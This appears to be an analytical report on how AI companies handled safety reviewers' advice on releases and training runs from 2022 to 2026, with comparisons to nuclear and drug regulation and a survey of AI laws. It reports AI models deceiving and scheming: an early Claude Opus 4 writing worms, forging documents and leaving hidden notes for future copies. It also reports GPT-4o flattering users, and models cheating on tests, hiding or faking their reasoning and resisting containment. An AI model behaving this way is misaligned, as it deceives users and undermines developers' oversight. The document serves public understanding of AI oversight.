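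The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their responses with those of users who keep the old one. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

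The A/B test misled OpenAI because it in effect measured user approval, which had also caused the model's flattery. The company had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believed that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so a test of whether users liked the result could not expose the fault. The experts' impression was vaguer but did not depend on user approval, and OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery to compare it with.

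OpenAI wrote that its testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. In November 2025, the New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post implied.

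The decision comes closer to an override than any other release described here, because the company knew that people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had expressed doubt, and went ahead anyway. It still doesn't meet the strict definition. According to OpenAI, the testers did not recommend against launching, and the company did not yet treat a model's personality as a safety matter that could block a release. Its rules covered biological weapons but not flattery, though relatives of some users later sued over what GPT-4o had told those users.

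OpenAI promised to change this by treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, based on qualitative judgments even when the A/B tests looked good. The promise puts more weight on testers' impressions, some of which will be wrong. That risk seems acceptable for an update that the company can postpone by a week, but the harm would be much greater if every unexplained misgiving could stop a model for months.

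### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and within days made it available to free users of its app. It did not publish a safety report with the model. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models, and had made a similar transparency commitment at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

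Tulsee Doshi, who managed the Gemini models, gave Google's explanation in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, a TechCrunch article of 3 April. She said that Google regarded the release as experimental and would publish the report when it made the model generally available. She also said that the company had already done its safety testing, including tests in which staff try to make the model misbehave.

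Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, twenty-two days after releasing the model. Outside experts complained that the card had little detail and did not mention Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework. In a fuller version, Google later reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitment. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

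This was late publication rather than a bypass or an override, because nobody has produced evidence that Google skipped a review or rejected its reviewers' advice. Google's defence relied mainly on calling the model "experimental". That is unconvincing for a model that anyone with an account could use, because the risk to the public depends on who has access and not on what the company calls the release. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction the same month, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, a spokesman said, it was not a frontier model.

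Google published the report three weeks after it released the model to users. A late report can still help researchers, but it can't inform a decision the company has already carried out. For reactors, the 1957 Act required the public report to come before the decision.

### Advice that a company followed

Anthropic itself published the bluntest safety advice of the period, which it had received from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive the people they work for. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model on 22 May 2025. According to the Claude 4 system card, the early version schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach a goal that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

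Apollo had seen the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, to frustrate its developers' intentions. The testers did not think these attempts would have worked in practice. Anthropic said it had found similar behaviour in its own tests of early versions. It attributed the behaviour mainly to a training fault that made the model too willing to obey harmful instructions, and judged that it had largely corrected this before the release.

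Anthropic followed the advice as far as public release was concerned, since it did not release the version Apollo had tested. This was probably a small sacrifice, because developers produce many intermediate versions and routinely keep training them, so there may never have been a plan to release this one. Anthropic relied on its own tests for the harder question of whether the final model was good enough, and the system card contains no second verdict from Apollo. McCullough had likewise vouched for PRDC's changed programme without asking his committee, although Anthropic at least had a different model and its own measurements to cite.

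Anthropic's staff reached a conclusion about biological weapons much like the AEC panel's "insufficient information". They had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need stricter protections, but they could no longer rule it out. The company released the model with those protections as a precaution. It could respond to the doubt without stopping the project because it had prepared the protections in advance.

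A similar doubt had delayed a release three months earlier, according to a 2026 TIME profile of Anthropic. In February 2025, trial results suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready, might help terrorists make biological weapons. Members of the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, studied the data for hours but still could not be sure. Anthropic held the model back for ten days until they were satisfied, then released it on 24 February with its existing level of protection.

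The reviewers said they did not know, and Anthropic delayed the release. The extra time was about as long as the whole period OpenAI's staff reportedly had to test GPT-4o. The story reflects well on Anthropic and comes from a magazine to which the company had given access, so it deserves the same caution as an unflattering story from a departed employee. It also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the doubt had lasted three months.

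OpenAI has also delayed releases. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. He added that the release needed particular care because a company cannot take such a model back once people have copied it. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

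Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's "High" level. Outside experts had commented on the method, and the model card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it did not. The recommendations concerned testing methods rather than the decision to release, but AI developers rarely tell the public which advice they have declined.

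### The missing total

The ways in which these decisions became public differ a great deal.

| Decision | Classification | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test with early GPT-4, 2022 | Bypass | A former employee, then Microsoft's correction |
| Launch of ChatGPT, 2022 | None, but outside directors say nobody told them | Former directors |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Attempted bypass, by Murati's account | A book, then testimony in a competitor's lawsuit |
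| Launch of GPT-4o, 2024 | Compressed review | Unnamed employees |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release held | A magazine profile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None, but late publication | Outsiders noticed that there was no report |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Close to an override | OpenAI's account, after users complained |
| Early Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Advice followed | Anthropic's system card |
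| gpt-oss, summer 2025 | Release held | Altman's announcement |

OpenAI accounts for six of the nine, counting the Bing test, which involved its model. It released some of the most widely used models of the period, many of its safety staff left and spoke to reporters, and a lawsuit forced its executives to testify. The count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI ignores its reviewers more often than other developers do, since a company with loyal staff and no hostile co-founder could have overridden its reviewers more often without anyone outside knowing.

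The publicly known cases are selected in both directions. Employees have little reason to tell a journalist that the company took their advice, and journalists have little reason to report it, while companies like to describe the times they waited. Routine decisions about a reviewer's request for another test, whether or not it was granted, mostly are not made public. Neither are objections that a reviewer never raised because the launch date seemed fixed.

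Nobody outside the companies knows how many times reviewers advised against something, so outsiders can't calculate what share of that advice developers override. Three overrides would be 30% of ten objections but 1% of three hundred. The count of overrides is also only a minimum.

Such a count is possible in drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For some applications, usually the difficult ones, it asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public. The committee only advises, as the Safeguards Committee did. The votes and the FDA's decisions are both on record, so researchers can compare them.

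In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008-2015*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a drug they had favoured.

In a later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021*, Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's actions agreed with 88% of the votes. The agency approved new drugs after 97% of the votes in favour, but refused them after only 67% of the votes against. Its departures from votes on new drugs were therefore mostly towards approval, which differs from the earlier finding.

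The two studies cover different years and kinds of decision, but part of the gap probably comes from when each study measured the FDA's response. A company can respond to a negative vote by supplying more data and win approval years later. A researcher who looks at the final outcome will count that as a departure from the committee's advice, while one who looks at the FDA's first response may count it as agreement. PRDC's case is ambiguous in the same way, because the Safeguards Committee had dropped its reservations by the time the AEC licensed the reactor.

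For a comparable count in AI, reviewers would have to record an answer to a definite question, such as whether the company should release this model on this date, and the company would have to publish both the answer and what it did. Most developers could publish yearly totals without revealing anything about how their models work. The totals would include decisions that were more cautious than the advice, which made up most of the 22% in the first FDA study, so they would not measure recklessness alone. At an AI developer, a chief executive who delayed a model that the safety staff had cleared would also be departing from their advice, and nobody would have much reason to leak that decision.

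## Objections to new products and training runs, 2026

A council of outside experts that OpenAI had appointed to advise it on users' well-being objected to erotica. The council was the closest counterpart in 2026 to the AEC's panel.

### The well-being council and adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman proposed letting people use ChatGPT for erotica, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Also in October 2025, OpenAI announced its council on well-being and AI, made up of researchers who study how technology affects emotions and mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising the company and asking it questions.

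OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would get around the age checks. The phrase "sexy suicide coach" made the headlines. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

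Like the Safeguards Committee in 1956, the council could only advise. It had no part in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only much larger harms. The council unanimously opposed the product, which was a firmer answer than the committee's "insufficient information". Its unanimity carries some weight because OpenAI had picked the members, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the company. But experts in mental health look for psychological harm, and they had no special authority on how much risk adults should be free to take.

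The objection about minors rested partly on the error rate of OpenAI's age-estimation system, which mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week. At that rate the system would misclassify some 12 million of them, though not all would look for erotica. OpenAI could make the check stricter, but that would shut out more adults. A better age check would not address the advisers' concern about emotional dependence, which applied to adults as well.

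In its published reply, OpenAI mostly described what the product would contain. A spokesperson told the Journal that adult mode would produce smut rather than pornography, and Engadget reported that it would be limited to text. These limits narrow the product but do not address the concern about dependence, since people become attached to a chatbot largely by talking to it.

By March 2026 OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* attributes the delay largely to the advisers. The faulty age check explains it equally well. If that is the reason, OpenAI could launch as soon as it has a better check, leaving half of the council's objection unanswered.

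According to the public record up to March, OpenAI continued with its plans after its advisers unanimously opposed them, but it did not launch the feature, which falls short of an override. There is also less evidence than for 1956, because the public has a newspaper's account of the briefing but no letter from the council. The case does resemble that of Lewis Strauss and the groundbreaking ceremony in one respect, because Altman announced the feature on X without first telling his staff and so committed himself publicly before the advisers gave their opinion.

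### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on Astra, an unreleased model. In tests over the previous few days, Astra had made large advances in coding and hacking, and OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, reported that OpenAI went on testing the model but stopped any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra and tightened its test environments.

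OpenAI was worried that Astra might find and exploit "zero-day" flaws by itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). These are weaknesses that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. OpenAI also delayed Astra's wider release.

The AEC panel used wording close to "cannot rule out", but the AEC let PRDC start building while researchers looked for the answer. OpenAI instead restricted work on Astra until it knew more. Its framework requires a halt only at the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra had reached that level. The company therefore acted slightly before the rule clearly applied, but its restrictions fell short of the halt the rule would have required.

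OpenAI described the slowdown more fully on 18 August and also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had involved other models. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued aims their developers did not intend.

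Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the pause came amid several departures. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems who had defended OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, had recently left, as had the company's head of ethics and two people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right, staff influenced the decision through the threat of resignation, which produces no written advice for anyone to accept or reject. Neither this article nor Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

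OpenAI paused some work, but only briefly. In September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it still released the model. By November GPT-6 Astra was publicly available and already had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The framework permits such a release if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish its reviewers' advice. The public therefore can't easily tell whether the people who raised the doubt in August were satisfied by the time of the release.

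Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause and argued that a developer should give itself "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety. By that test, a three-week pause can be adequate and a six-month pause too short, but outsiders can't apply this test unless they know what the standard is.

### METR reviews Anthropic's case for carrying on

Anthropic took the opposite position that August, a few days before OpenAI's second announcement, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The report was apparently its Risk Report for August 2026, part of which METR then reviewed.

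The part in question was about misalignment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as a chain of eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment which Anthropic had not noticed, and which affected a model's behaviour everywhere, was "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models made such misalignment "unlikely".
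- Experience with training processes that Anthropic had deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour made it "somewhat unlikely".
- An examination of how Anthropic had trained these particular models also made it "somewhat unlikely".
- Tests of the finished models made it "unlikely".

Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail together, but these might. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could pass Anthropic's assessment, and earlier models could have passed theirs the same way. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its argument, conceding that models may realise they are being tested more often than it believed.

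Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

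They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is their most damaging criticism, because readers can learn almost nothing about the risk from an assessment that would come out "low" whether the risk was low or high.

Limited ability is a good reason for reassurance, but it stops being one as models improve. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself.

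A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. By late November Anthropic had announced that it met that threshold.

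METR's October review is the closest parallel to the 1956 letter among the AI cases. Both groups of reviewers knew of nothing that showed the project was unsafe, but thought the evidence too weak to give assurance. METR was more optimistic, giving a best guess that the risk was low. The Safeguards Committee wrote eight weeks before the commissioners voted, whereas METR delivered its opinion three months after the date the report covered, when Anthropic was already using the models. METR did not recommend that Anthropic stop using any of them, so Anthropic did not override anyone by continuing.

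The reviewers' independence had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. METR changed its wording slightly but none of its conclusions. For the November review, METR had far more access. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers if it had. That is a clear improvement on the AEC's conduct in the summer of 1956, when it tried to keep its advisers' letter out of the public record.

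### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several slowdowns. The paragraph that drew most attention was about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces that paragraph. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so it delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

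Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date. Its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Some news reports treated these decisions as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei on the filters but described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

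When Anthropic finishes a model more capable than any before it, the company will also wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. More than a hundred employees were moving to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had moved in recent months.

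Anthropic's own rules did not clearly require any of this, because in February it had dropped its unconditional promise to stop when its safeguards fell short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as the company's shares, first listed eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But one day's price is weak evidence of what a delay costs, especially when other news may have affected it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating that weekend.

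A reader of StanislavKrym's post called Archimedes asked whether this was a real pause. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using the time and computing power for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Neither could settle the question, because outsiders do not know Anthropic's original schedule. The outside evaluators Anthropic had begun to embed, with access much like an employee's, could in principle check.

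Even a real delay may not slow the technology much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) gave estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development with a mathematical model of research speed.

| Measure | Estimated median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research becomes automated | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
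| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposed as a law | The same milestones: about 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and a new pretraining run is only one source of progress. The waiting period matters more because it interrupts the cycle in which each new model speeds up work on the next, and it does so every time. Lifland thought the model behind the estimates slightly underestimated the effect of the pretraining delay. All the estimates depend on assumptions about automated research that nobody has yet been able to test, so the contrast between the rows is more trustworthy than any single number.

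The figure of 2 to 3 days also measures only the delay in dangerous abilities arriving. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to secure the model against theft and align it better. If a thief would otherwise have stolen the weights, six weeks of security work could be worth far more than the table implies. Anthropic has not published a measure of either improvement, so the benefit is as hard to check as the cost.

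The argument about weeks stems from a disagreement about what it would take to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make the risks "very small" with careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that "we would stop" if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, because nobody yet knows how to align an AI much more capable than people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly calls the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "still woefully inadequate".

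Six weeks of diligent work before a run is a serious precaution if Amodei is right, but on his critics' view it is a bit like giving PRDC six more weeks to finish its calculations when the panel wanted years of operating experience. The critics have some support, since METR found in its October review that the methods themselves were too weak to rule out misalignment, and Anthropic did not say it expected to have better ones by January.

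### What staff fear and what they formally advised

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published the broadest account so far of doubts inside the two companies, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

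The objectors argued that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating on them. Developers have tried to catch the cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the newest internal models reportedly show less of their reasoning, and some produce a false version of it. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit first.

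OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to one remedy under discussion, keeping the strongest models for the companies' own use. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the spokesperson said, adding that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining, so Anthropic had evidently decided on it before the article appeared.

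Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and people who work with unreleased models know things that others don't. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who speak to a reporter about danger are not a random sample. Mills also wrote only that the sources were familiar with the debates, so they may not all share the fears.

More importantly, the Safeguards Committee made a recommendation, whereas the employees in the Axios report gave opinions. The committee was an appointed body answering a specific question about a named reactor, in a letter to the official responsible. The employees were describing what they and their colleagues believed about a whole class of models. The article does not mention a safety team that advised against a particular release or training run, or an executive who rejected such advice. At the time, both companies were holding back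 models that the staff considered unsafe to release, so the staff and executives were, for the moment, in agreement on releases. The real conflict was with the employees who wanted training to stop, because both companies intended to continue it.

### Advice against a training run

None of the public cases described here, from the Bing test of 2022 to Anthropic's delay in November 2026, shows a safety team formally advising against a training run and being overruled. The closest examples are unnamed employees telling Axios that training should stop, and METR finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But the employees do not appear to have spoken for a review body, and METR gave no advice about training.

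There may be no case of a safety researcher at an AI developer opposing a training run. These researchers chose to work for a developer, and many of them think that making AI safe requires studying the most capable models. They are more likely to ask for better monitoring during a run than to oppose the run.

But if there were a dispute over a training run, the public would be less likely to hear of it than of a dispute over a release. A release has a date, customers and often a published safety report, and outsiders can notice when the report is missing, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company can begin a training run without anyone outside knowing. A developer may also never ask its safety staff to approve or reject the run. Most published frameworks base their reviews on a model's abilities, which staff can measure only after some of the training is done. PRDC, by contrast, had to apply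 to the AEC before it could build, which gave the panel an application to write about.

Both leading companies proposed creating a step of this kind in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI proposed safety documentation for training runs. Amodei wanted a law that would require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would let the government block either. Lifland supported that power but doubted that anyone could use it without making contested judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

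Anthropic's delay shows how little an outsider can reconstruct without such a document. In the autumn the company judged that it was not ready for a training run planned for November. Amodei attributed the decision to "we", and in that paragraph he does not mention what the safety staff had advised. The announcement would read the same whether they had asked for six weeks and Anthropic had agreed, or they had asked for six months and Anthropic had shortened the review.

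## Laws, lawsuits and staff disclosures about internal safety decisions

Outsiders have mostly relied on insiders to learn what a developer's safety staff advised. Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts gave its insiders a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The company has since dropped those contracts, and new laws and lawsuits have created other ways to find out. However, none of the laws described here requires a developer to publish its reviewers' objections.

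### Resignations and the right to warn

Both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch on 13 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, did not publicly criticise the company. Jan Leike wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawyers have since quoted that line in several lawsuits, including in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so his criticism was not specific to the GPT-4o launch.

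The same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported why so few former employees spoke out. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million.

Sam Altman answered that the clause should not have existed, that he had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, with Altman's signature on them, though he may have signed without reading closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise.

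On 4 June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation
- to let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
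- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In 2024 an executive who overrode the safety staff's advice and released a model would usually have broken no law, so an employee who disclosed the override had little protection.

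In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. It later added this commitment to its scaling policy. Employees' accounts of the hurried GPT-4o tests also appeared that July, but the employees still withheld their names. Ordinary confidentiality duties still applied, and no large developer had clearly accepted the fourth request.

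### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

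These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment. It now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who reviews them or what happens if the reviewers object, so an override can be legal. For example, OpenAI's framework allows Leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a rejection alone would not break the law. A bypass is riskier because skipping a review that the framework requires is a failure to comply with it.

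By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Google would struggle to defend its three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro under this rule if the model was large enough to be covered. The report does not have to include the recommendations of the company's own reviewers. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so a developer could not claim that its reviewers were satisfied when they weren't. If it left out a serious objection, the Attorney General would have to argue that the omission made the whole report misleading.

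The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term is narrowly defined. It covers death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. On the published facts, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of these, because no injuries were reported and it happened during a test.

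SB 53 gives no state official the power to approve a model beforehand or stop its release.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to silence certain employees and from retaliating against them. An employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with officers or directors accused in it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

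The new section grants much of what the 2024 letter asked for, but it does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It covers only employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation. Outside testers, such as the staff of METR or Apollo Research, are not the developer's employees, and neither were the experts on OpenAI's well-being council.

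The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A reviewer who has concluded only that there is too little information to tell whether the work is dangerous, as the AEC's panel did, might not qualify on the second ground. That reviewer would have a stronger claim to protection if the company had also broken its framework.

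### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which dropped the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law.

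Under New York's amended RAISE Act, large developers must publish frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk (2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act has no whistleblower section like California's.

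New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In principle the office might ask about reviewers' advice. But both state laws face a federal threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

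The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

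Under that chapter, a company with a model that poses "systemic risk" must give the Commission's AI Office a report on it, normally by the time of release. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice informed the decision. The code does not expressly require the report to mention internal reviewers' objections, though an honest description might well do so. The public gets at most a summary of the report.

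The Commission can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It does not license models before release, so this power resembles the AEC's power to suspend a permit more than its power to refuse one. The other two systems have no such power.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
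|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must a company disclose that its reviewers disagreed? | No | No, unless new rules add this | Not expressly, but it must tell the AI Office how it decided |
| Can a regulator stop a release? | No | No | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

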